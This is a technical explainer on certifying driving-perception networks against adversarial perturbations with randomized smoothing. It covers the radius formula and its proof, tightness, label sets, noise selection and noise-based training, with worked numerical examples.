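# Certified robustness of driving perception by randomized smoothing

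## What a robustness certificate says about a perception model

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a machine-learning model's answer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most frequent answer across them. The frequency of that answer is used to calculate a distance within which no change to the input, however it is chosen, can alter the answer. This result is called a robustness certificate. In automated driving, the models are perception models, neural networks that use camera images and other sensor data to label signs, outline vehicles and forecast where other road users will go.

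### How a small change misleads a network

A car's camera photographs a stop sign, and a network labels it correctly. Someone then adds a small sticker that a human driver would ignore, and the network labels the sign a yield sign. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call this a classic example. The sticker works because the attacker searched for a pattern that would cause an error, whereas dirt of the same size would probably have no effect. A change found by such a search is an adversarial perturbation, and an input that contains one is an adversarial example.

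Finding an adversarial perturbation is not difficult and takes little computation. A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it lowers the correct label's score relative to the others. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, then moves every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Each shift has little effect alone, but an image has hundreds of thousands of values, and the effects add up. Random noise of the same size rarely produces such a perturbation because the effects of its shifts mostly cancel out.

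*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists published work on targets other than signs: vehicle detection, trajectory prediction, lane segmentation, laser-scanner perception and the mapping a vehicle uses to locate itself.

### Measuring the change

A proof about small changes needs a measure of their size, and randomized smoothing usually uses the ℓ2 norm. If the input values change by d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the norm is √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²), with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

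*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates how large a change a norm of 1.0 allows. On the usual brightness range of 0 to 255, it is enough to move one pixel across the whole range, ten pixels by about 80 each, a hundred by about 25 each, or a thousand by about 8 each. Spread over a whole large image, the same norm allows very little change to each pixel. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, and shifting each by a single brightness step already gives a norm of about 7.

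The stop sign is a good example of why people want certificates, but the sticker is also too large a change on this scale for an ordinary ℓ2 certificate to cover. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels and shifts every colour value there by half the range, the change has a norm of about 17, whereas the largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues tabulate results on photographs is 3. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore treat stickers as a different kind of attack, one that changes a few pixels by any amount.

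### Why surviving attacks is not proof

Developers can defend a model by attacking it themselves and training it on the perturbations that succeed. This is adversarial training, which Cohen and colleagues in 2019 called the most successful empirical defence to date. A defence is empirical if the only evidence for it is that known attacks fail. Developers want to train against the worst perturbation in the neighbourhood of each image, but an attack algorithm finds a bad one that may not be the worst. The measured loss can therefore be lower than the true worst case, and a harmful perturbation may exist even when an attack fails to find one.

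Lecuyer and colleagues recall that attackers soon broke defensive distillation, which its inventors had presented as a robust defence. Another attack produced perturbations that survive rotation and rescaling. Before that attack, other researchers had argued that adversarial examples would seldom matter in the real world because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the image, which would have been reassuring for a moving car.

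A certificate rules out every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that nobody has thought of. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that being certifiable and being robust are logically independent. Heavy training on distorted images may make a model hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if those distances are tiny, the certificates cover only tiny perturbations.

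### The base model and the smoothed model

Smoothing involves two models that are often confused. The base model f is the ordinary trained network. The smoothed model g is built from f and returns the answer that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input x. In symbols, g(x) is the answer c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c), where each noise value has standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

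The certificate applies only to the smoothed model g. The base model remains as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as before, and a vehicle that runs it without smoothing gets no protection from the certificate.

A smoothed model's prediction is stable because the noisy versions of an image and those of a slightly altered copy have nearly the same distribution when the alteration is small compared with the noise level. The base model must therefore give each answer with nearly the same frequency on both sets, so an answer with a comfortable lead on the first must still lead on the second. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. For a 224-by-224 colour image and a noise level of 0.25, the typical norm of the noise is about 97, while the radius that Cohen and colleagues pair with that noise level is 0.5.

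The certified radius R is the distance from the input within which the smoothed model's output provably stays in a chosen set. For a sign classifier, the set might contain only the label "stop", or every label that requires the car to slow down. The larger set allows a radius at least as large, because the output may change from one label to another within the set.

When the model's answers on the noisy copies vary too much to support a conclusion, the procedure abstains, returning no answer or no certificate. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) counts every pixel on which a smoothed model abstains as an error, because downstream systems still lack the answer they need.

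### Exact, conservative and probabilistic certification

Some alternatives to smoothing involve no chance. One is exact verification, which determines whether any perturbation within a given radius of an input changes the model's answer. It encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints for a solver to check. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. In the worst case, the solver has to consider every on-and-off combination of the units whose state the perturbation can flip, and each additional unit doubles the number of combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect to find an algorithm that is fast on every network.

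Conservative verification either proves that no harmful perturbation exists or gives no result, and it may give no result even when the model is robust. Some conservative methods work layer by layer, bounding the values a perturbed input could produce. Others use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output scores never move more than L times as far as the input does. With ℓ2 distances, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. A network with L = 1 and a gap of 0.7 therefore has a certified radius of about 0.5, and finding it takes one pass through the network.

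Randomized smoothing estimates the base model's answer frequencies from samples because they cannot be computed exactly, so its certificate holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

In 2019 this concession made it possible to certify models at the scale of ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that serves as a standard test. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had scaled past networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and even those networks needed training that limited what they could learn. Bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a whole network were very loose for expressive models, and the layer-by-layer methods depended on particular architectures. None of these methods worked at ImageNet scale. Smoothing did because it needs only the base model's outputs, not access to its internals.

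Exact verification has since made fair progress, but it does not yet handle street scenes. The tasks in the field's annual competition show its current limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tasks that involve an image classifier with 138 million parameters, traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million, and a cut-down object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A 1,024-by-1,024 street scene has nearly 400 times as many pixels. In the task on camera movement, the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Inclusion in the competition does not mean that a tool can solve a task. Even small networks remain difficult to verify. On six of them, all trained to be certifiable, the verifier that later won the competition ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, with a limit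 of 1,000 seconds per task. For the hardest network, it ran out of time on 14.33% of tasks.

Deterministic methods can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Exact methods have no sampling error, but they still depend on correct software and finite-precision arithmetic.

The conservative methods have advanced more. Engineers now build the Lipschitz limit into the network from the start, usually by constraining each layer to L = 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports such models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. On Cityscapes, a standard set of urban street scenes, Massena and colleagues certified a constrained segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, in about 0.1 seconds per image, while smoothing took about 60 seconds. At a radius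 of 0.1, the constrained network had 81.80% of pixels certified as correct and smoothing had 83.13%; at 0.17, the figures were 77.34% and 84.84%. The comparison is a little uneven because the smoothing runs used only 100 images and a different, unconstrained network, but it is plausible that smoothing certifies somewhat more pixels and is far too slow for a moving car.

In 2019, only smoothing could certify large image models, but this is no longer true. Its remaining advantage is that it lets users choose the base model freely. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that Lipschitz methods have certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. A team that wants a certificate for a transformer, or for a model it cannot rebuild, still has good reason to use smoothing.

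### From privacy to robustness

The method began in research on databases. Differential privacy is a guarantee that the published result of a computation reveals little about any one record. The computation includes random noise, and for any two databases d and d′ that differ by at most one unit, and any set S of results, it must satisfy

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ,

where small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that an image can play the part of the database and its pixels the part of the records. A network with suitable noise then cannot react strongly to a small change in the pixels.

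Since scores lie between 0 and 1, each label's average score obeys the same inequality as the probabilities. The inequality gives a floor for the leading label's average score under perturbation and a ceiling for each other label's. If the floor is above every ceiling, the label cannot change, and the prediction is certified. This holds whenever the leading label's average score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a lead of 0.8 to 0.2 passes because the threshold is about 0.57, while a lead of 0.7 to 0.3 fails because the threshold is about 0.84.

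Lecuyer and colleagues ran their system, PixelDP, on Google's Inception network, making it the first certified defence at ImageNet scale. Its guarantee was loose, meaning that the smoothed model was always more robust than the certificate showed. Li and colleagues obtained a larger radius in 2018 with tools from information theory, but their guarantee was also loose. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight bound, meaning that nobody can improve it using the answer probabilities alone. Their analysis no longer involved privacy, so they renamed the method randomized smoothing. Their ImageNet model classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

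### The three parts of a certificate

A complete certificate specifies the inputs it covers, the property of the output that stays the same across them, and the confidence level. For example, a certificate for one photograph might state that the smoothed model classifies every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of the photograph as "stop sign", and that the procedure used to produce the certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false one.

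A certificate covers the inputs in a ball around one image. The next frame from a moving car will almost always fall outside that ball, because an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows very little change. The smoothed model may well give the same answer on the next frame, but guaranteeing this would require a separate certificate. Changes caused by rain, glare or a turned camera also fall outside the ball unless the certificate is designed to cover them.

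The certified property depends on the task. Researchers have extended smoothing from classification to segmentation, where the certificate concerns the class of each pixel, to object detection, where it concerns the position and label of a box, and to trajectory prediction, where the chosen set may contain all paths close enough to the true one. For a classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can receive a large certified radius for that prediction. Detecting the error requires comparing the prediction with the true label, which is available for test data but not on the road.

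The certificate has a confidence level because it is computed from random noise samples. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability α to 0.001 in most of their experiments, hence the 0.1% in the example. This figure applies to the sampling, not to the chance that the car misreads a sign.

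## From class probabilities under noise to a certified radius

The certified radius of a smoothed model depends on how far the most frequent label leads the others on noisy copies of the input. The derivation is easiest to follow if we treat the label probabilities as exact, although in practice we can only estimate them from samples.

### The formula

Let A be the most probable label under noise, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed model returns A for every input closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

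R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw falls below z, and the inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z. Half the curve lies below its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. About four fifths of it lies below 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.2) ≈ −0.84. Φ⁻¹ therefore converts a probability into a distance in standard deviations, and multiplying by σ converts that into a distance between inputs.

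If there are only two answers, A and "not A", then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This two-way form is also valid when there are many labels, because no runner-up can have a probability above 1 − p_A, but the radius may be smaller than necessary. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the two-way form gives no positive radius once p_A falls to one half, whereas the full form still can.

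With σ = 0.5, the two-way form gives these radii:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

Raising p_A from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0.50 to 0.85. As p_A approaches 1, the radius grows without limit. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so a base model that returns A with probability 1 must return A almost everywhere.

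### Finding the worst base model

The theorem makes no assumption about the base model, which may be a transformer, a decision tree or a procedure that uses random numbers. The proof therefore has to hold for the worst model that fits the given probabilities. The proof is simplest with two classes, and we use σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8 as example values.

For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of the perturbed input form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. The region of input space where the base model answers A contains 80% of the first cloud. The smoothed model still answers A at x + δ if this region also contains more than half of the second cloud, so the certificate depends on the smallest share of the second cloud that the region could contain.

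Suppose someone wanted to build the worst possible A region out of small patches of space. Each patch brings in some of the first cloud, which counts towards the required 80%, and some of the second cloud, which the builder wants to leave out. The best patches to take are those where the second cloud is thin relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio of the densities at a point z is

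density of second cloud / density of first cloud = exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant),

where δᵀz measures how far z lies in the direction of δ. The ratio is the same at every point of a plane at right angles to δ, and it rises steadily from one such plane to the next in the direction of δ. The builder therefore starts at the end of space that the perturbation moves away from and takes everything up to a flat plane, stopping when the region holds 80% of the first cloud. A model with a single flat boundary is a linear classifier, so the worst base model is linear.

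The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, confirms that no other region does worse. Call the flat-sided region S, let t be the density ratio at its boundary, and let T be any other region that holds at least as much of the first cloud. The points that T has and S lacks all lie beyond the plane, where the second cloud is more than t times as dense as the first. The points that S has and T lacks all lie on the near side, where it is at most t times as dense. Writing P₁ and P₂ for a region's share of the two clouds, this gives

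P₂(T) − P₂(S) ≥ t · (P₁(T) − P₁(S)) ≥ 0,

so T holds at least as much of the second cloud as S does. Neyman and Pearson were interested in statistical tests. A statistician sees one observation and has to decide which of two distributions it came from, and the test that detects the second distribution most often, for a given rate of false alarms, compares the density ratio with a threshold. The two problems are the same. An attack on a smoothed model can succeed only as far as the noisy clouds before and after the perturbation are distinguishable.

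The rest takes place on a line. The plane lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, which is 0.42 with the numbers above. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud straight towards the plane, so the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the norm of δ. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the probability of A in the worst case:

P(A at x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

After a perturbation of norm 0.2, the probability of the top class is still at least Φ(0.84 − 0.40) ≈ 0.67. This lower bound falls to one half when the centre of the Gaussian reaches the plane, at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.42. The bound does not depend on the direction of δ, because the Gaussian has the same shape in every direction, so the certified region is a ball. The formula for the radius also does not include the number of pixels.

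With more than two labels, a second bound limits how much the probability of the runner-up, B, can rise. The worst-case region for B lies opposite A's, in the direction of the perturbation, and its probability can grow to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the lower bound for A equal to the upper bound for B gives Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ, and solving for R gives the full formula. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same two bounds and stresses that they depend only on the probability and the distance, whatever the architecture or the image.

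The direct proof needs a density ratio simple enough to write down, as it is for Gaussian noise on a single image. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, randomize whole training sets by drawing random subsets and adding noise to them, which produces a mixture with far too many components to write the ratio down. They instead limit how far apart the two distributions can be, using f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between distributions.

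### Why the radius cannot be larger without further knowledge

Cohen and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for any perturbation δ larger than R, some base model has exactly the probabilities p_A and p_B at x but its smoothed version returns a different label at x + δ. The theorem requires only that p_A and p_B add up to at most 1, which true probabilities always do. The flat-sided model from the first proof serves as the example. Any certified region that contains the ball of radius R and extends beyond it, such as a larger ball, would therefore be wrong for at least one model with these probabilities.

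For a two-class linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary at any noise level. Smoothing doesn't change the classifier's predictions, because a Gaussian centred on one side of the boundary always has more than half its mass on that side. For an input 0.42 from the boundary, with σ = 0.5, the probability of its label is about 0.80 and the radius is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. With σ = 1, the probability falls to about 0.66, but the radius is still 1 × 0.42 = 0.42.

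Tightness also explains why the formula has lasted. The review of certified methods in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still credits Gaussian smoothing with the strongest known ℓ2 radius.

Neural networks are not linear, however, and their smoothed versions usually resist larger perturbations than the certificate covers. Delattre and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the certificate's worst case, in which the classifier switches class suddenly at a plane, while a trained network's scores tend to change more gradually. The formula does not account for this because p_A and p_B contain no information about how gradually the scores change.

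### The same guarantee as a limit on steepness

Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, published separate proofs of a more general result shortly after Cohen and colleagues released theirs. Take any function h of the input with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so it changes by at most r/σ when the input moves a distance r.

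To recover the radius, let h be 1 where the base model returns a given label and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is that label's probability. A perturbation of norm r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ, so it stays positive while r is less than σ/2 times its initial value, which is the same R as before.

Salman and colleagues proved the statement by bounding the slope of ĥ at a point where its value is p. The slope is again largest for the flat-sided region, where it equals the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. That height is small when p is near 0 or 1, but Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale at p by the reciprocal of the height, so the largest possible slope after the conversion is 1/σ everywhere.

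The conversion gives a much larger radius for confident predictions. Salman and colleagues also give a simpler bound of √(2/π)/σ on the slope of the raw probability, but under that bound even a label with all the votes gets a radius of only about 0.63σ. Their second proof implies that the raw slope is never more than half that bound, which doubles the radius to about 1.25σ. Both radii are far below the 2.33σ that the converted form gives at p_A = 0.99 in the two-way case.

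This form also makes smoothing comparable to Lipschitz networks, which engineers constrain layer by layer. Brau and colleagues describe smoothing as the same kind of limit, obtained by averaging instead of by construction, with a constant that depends only on the noise level. The divisor for a Lipschitz network is √2·L because L limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. For smoothing it is 2/σ, because each label's converted score has its own limit, so one can fall at the full rate while another rises at the full rate.

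### Certifying a chosen set of labels

The same proof also covers a chosen set of labels, such as all kinds of vehicle. It applies to a new base model that runs the original one and outputs "inside" if the resulting label is in the set and "outside" otherwise. The probability of "inside", p_S, is the sum of the probabilities of the labels in the set. If p_S is above one half, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_S).

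The argument works equally well for a set of predicted paths as for a short list of labels. The set must be the same before and after the perturbation, because the proof compares the probabilities that noisy versions of the original and perturbed inputs fall in one fixed region. The set of all vehicle labels meets this requirement, but "the two labels with the most votes on this image" does not, because those labels can change with the input.

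Suppose a base model receives copies of a street scene with added noise of σ = 0.5 and labels an object "car" with probability 0.45, "truck" with probability 0.35 and "road" with probability 0.20.

The certificate for "car" alone compares it with the runner-up, "truck". From tables, Φ⁻¹(0.45) = −0.1257 and Φ⁻¹(0.35) = −0.3853, so

R = 0.25 × (−0.1257 + 0.3853) = 0.25 × 0.2596 ≈ 0.06.

The two-way form would certify no radius, since 0.45 is below one half. At this distance, the worst-case base model gives car and truck probabilities of about 0.40 each, so any larger perturbation could put truck ahead.

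Now merge car and truck into "vehicle", with probability 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. Since Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.8416,

R = 0.5 × 0.8416 ≈ 0.42.

The radius is more than six times as large with the same network and noisy copies, because predictions that switch between car and truck no longer reduce it.

The original smoothed model, which chooses among car, truck and road, can return "road" inside the larger ball, because car and truck can split the vehicle probability. At a distance of 0.3, the probability of "vehicle" is at least Φ(0.8416 − 0.6) ≈ 0.60 and that of "road" is at most 0.40. If both bounds hold with equality and car and truck have 0.30 each, the original model returns "road", while the merged model correctly returns "vehicle".

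A smaller radius does hold for the original labels. The larger of the two vehicle probabilities is always at least half their sum, so one of them must beat "road" as long as the sum is more than twice the probability of "road". The three probabilities add up to 1, so this means keeping "vehicle" above 2/3. Its floor at distance r is Φ(0.8416 − r/0.5), and Φ⁻¹(2/3) = 0.4307, which gives

r = 0.5 × (0.8416 − 0.4307) = 0.5 × 0.4109 ≈ 0.21.

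Comparing only "car" with "road" would give 0.25 × (−0.1257 + 0.8416) ≈ 0.18, so adding up the vehicle votes helps here too.

No radius larger than 0.21 can be certified from the three probabilities. If the "road" region lies at the far end of the space in the direction of the perturbation, its probability rises as fast as possible and reaches 1/3 at a distance of 0.21. The probability of "car" at that distance can be anything from about 0.30 to 0.45, depending on how "car" and "truck" divide the remaining space. Some division therefore gives all three classes a probability of exactly 1/3, and "road" can win under a slightly larger perturbation.

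| Claim | Radius |
|---|---|
| The original model returns "car" | 0.06 |
| The original model returns "car" or "truck" | 0.21 |
| The merged model returns "vehicle" | 0.42 |

The problem gets worse as the set grows, because the averaging argument requires the total for a set of k labels to stay above k/(k + 1). If five kinds of vehicle shared the 0.80, the threshold would be 5/6, which is more than 0.80, so the argument would certify nothing. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia et al., 2019) also sums the probabilities of groups of labels, but to find a radius within which a label stays among the k most probable.

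It is usually better to merge the labels before counting votes and pass the merged label to the rest of the system. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does this for pixels whose predicted label switches between "rider" and "person", certifying them as "human". If the car's planner acts on the original label instead, the applicable radius is 0.21.

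### When the base model changes gradually

The certified radius can be larger if more is known about the base model than its label probabilities. The worst case in the proof is a base model whose output jumps from one answer to another at a plane. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, explain that a base model with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump, so its smoothed version must change more slowly than the standard bound allows. This argument requires the smoothed model to average scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes, because a label always jumps at a boundary.

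At its steepest, such a score falls from 1 to 0 along a ramp of length 1/L, which replaces the jump in the proof. Averaging a ramp over Gaussian noise gives the same result as averaging a jump over Gaussian noise plus a uniform shift of width 1/L. The variance of that shift is 1/(12L²), so for moderate probabilities the radius grows roughly as if the noise level had risen from σ to √(σ² + 1/(12L²)), without adding any noise to the base model's input.

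Delattre and colleagues illustrate their version of this idea with σ = 0.12 and L = 4. With these values, the ramp calculation gives an increase in the radius from about 0.10 to 0.12 at an average score of 0.8. At σ = 0.5, the same L increases the radius by only about 1%. They find that the gain shrinks as the leading probability approaches 1, so the method helps least on predictions that already have large radii.

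Establishing L is harder. Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network it is too loose to be useful. For a 110-layer residual network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues report a product of about 10 billion, while a search for the steepest points near the data found 19. For LiResNet, a network with Lipschitz limits built in, the figures are 6 and 4.8.

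The search results cannot support a certificate, because a search may miss the steepest spot and return too small an L, which makes the radius too large. Delattre and colleagues therefore present their improved accuracy curves as approximations that help explain the gap between certified and observed robustness, not as guarantees. Brau and colleagues warn of a similar error in Lipschitz networks. The usual method for computing a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes every radius too large.

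A network with a proven Lipschitz bound avoids this problem. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines smoothing with a backbone whose Lipschitz constant is at most 2. If the averaged scores satisfy that bound, the ramp calculation adds about 15% to the radius at σ = 0.25 and 4% at σ = 0.5. These gains are modest, given that the base model can no longer be chosen freely.

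### When the system discards some noisy copies

It can also help to discard noisy copies that violate a known constraint on real inputs or leave the base model unsure, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives conditions under which the resulting vote shares support a radius. The filter applies only to the noisy copies, so an attacker can still move the input anywhere in the ball.

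Suppose the filter keeps one noisy copy in ten, and nine tenths of the survivors get label A. The vote share is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy survives and gets label A is 0.09. The proof applies to the second number because "survives and gets label A" describes a fixed region of space. It doesn't apply to the vote share, which is a ratio whose denominator, the survival rate, also changes when the input moves.

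Khilji and colleagues show that the ordinary formula remains valid with the share as its input if the set that the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the example, with one rival label, the radius is then σΦ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28σ. Without convexity, the joint probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 still give a valid radius, but it is only (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.49σ.

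A filter that keeps only confident answers is typically not convex, because it removes a strip around the decision boundary and leaves two separate pieces. Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which the filter keeps values below −1, labelled 0, and values above 1, labelled 1. For an input at −0.1, label 0 has a vote share of 0.576, so the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the smoothed answer changes at 0, a distance of 0.1, which is exactly the radius the joint probabilities give. They found the same error with a confidence filter that other researchers had released, where labels changed inside the radii computed from vote shares.

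They also prove that vote shares alone cannot certify a radius without some control over the filter. For any share between one half and 1, some filter produces that share with a decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. An intermediate approach bounds the spread of the surviving copies at every possible centre. In an example where the filter keeps two parallel bands and the true distance to the boundary is 0.1, this approach gives a radius of 0.095. The joint probabilities give 0.041, and the ordinary formula gives 0.119, which exceeds the true distance. On a trained image classifier with a similar filter, the spread bound certified more images than the joint probabilities did and needed no additional model runs.

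Correcting out-of-range pixels in a noisy copy is safer than discarding the copy. Gaussian noise pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1, and a system can clip them to that range before passing the copy to the base model. The ordinary radius still holds because clipping applies the same fixed rule to every copy and removes none, so it counts as part of the base model.

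## Choosing the noise level and preparing the base model

The certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on the noise level σ both directly and through p_A, because heavier noise makes images harder for the base model to recognise. These two effects cancel exactly for a linear classifier but not for a neural network, so practitioners have to choose σ and then prepare a network to recognise images at that noise level.

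### What more noise gains and loses

Certifying a radius r requires the base model to give its top label to at least Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies. For r = 0.5, that share is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.50 and 69.1% at σ = 1.00. More noise lowers the required share, but it also hides detail that the model uses to classify the image. For example, the digits on a speed limit sign disappear into the noise well before the sign's outline does.

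Cohen and colleagues trained a separate 50-layer network for each σ and measured the trade-off on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is the smoothed model's standard accuracy.

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
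| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 costs 23 points of standard accuracy and makes it possible to certify 12% of images at radius 3.0. The zeros don't mean that the models fail at those distances. They come from the sampling ceiling, the largest radius that a given number of samples can certify, which is about 3.8σ for the 100,000 samples in this experiment. (The summary table at the front of the paper pairs the 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50. That must be a slip, since the ceiling there is 1.9.)

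A vehicle runs one smoothed model, so the rows of the table matter more than the best entry in each column. No model in the table has both 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0.

Picking σ separately for each image could avoid the trade-off, but it can invalidate the certificate. The proof compares two noise clouds of the same width, and an attacker who changes the image may also change the σ that the system picks. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they smooth the choice of σ as well. One network picks σ from noisy copies of the image and gets its own certified radius. Another classifies the image using that σ, which gives a second radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. The two failure probabilities add up, and on small images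 the time per certificate rises from about 14 to 23 seconds.

Choosing σ per image is of doubtful benefit to anyone who already knows the radius they need. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned version of this system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. In the same table, a fixed σ of 0.50 without fine-tuning certified 64.4% and 52.4%. At radius 2.0, a fixed σ of 1.00 certified 24.0%, compared with the system's 17.0%. Choosing σ per image makes more sense when one system has to do reasonably well at every radius.

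### Why a network trained on clean images fails

A model trained only on clean photographs rarely labels enough noisy copies of an image correctly to yield a certified radius. Almost all of these copies lie far from the original, in a region that contains no natural images, so the model was never trained on inputs like them.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. An established smoothing method certified 55.7% of images with a noise-trained network and 10.6% with an ordinary one, which is about what guessing would achieve. These figures are for Laplace noise and an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes), so they aren't comparable with the table above. However, an ordinary network has the same problem with Gaussian noise.

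### Training on noisy images

The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and otherwise train as usual. The aim is for the model to predict the correct label with high probability under noise. The average score that the model gives the correct label over noisy copies is a smooth version of that probability. Cohen and colleagues explain that training raises the average logarithm of this score, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average score, so training raises a lower bound on the latter.

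The training noise should match the noise at certification. With σ fixed at 0.50 for certification, Cohen and colleagues found that any other training level lowered certified accuracy, and that too little training noise did more harm than too much. Comparing three values of σ therefore requires three training runs. Training with noise doesn't make certification slower, but the resulting network has lower standard accuracy. The developer also has to own the training data and be free to change the network.

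### Training against attacks on the smoothed model

Noise training prepares a network for typical noisy copies of an image, but not for noisy copies of an image that an attacker has altered. In 2019, Salman and colleagues added noisy copies of altered images to training. Their method draws a few noisy copies of a training image, averages the network's label probabilities over them, and calculates how each pixel value affects that average. It then changes the image slightly in the direction that most lowers the correct label's average probability, and repeats the process while keeping the image within a set ℓ2 distance of the original. The network then trains on noisy copies of the altered image. The attack has to target the average because many perturbations that fool the base model stop working once noise is added.

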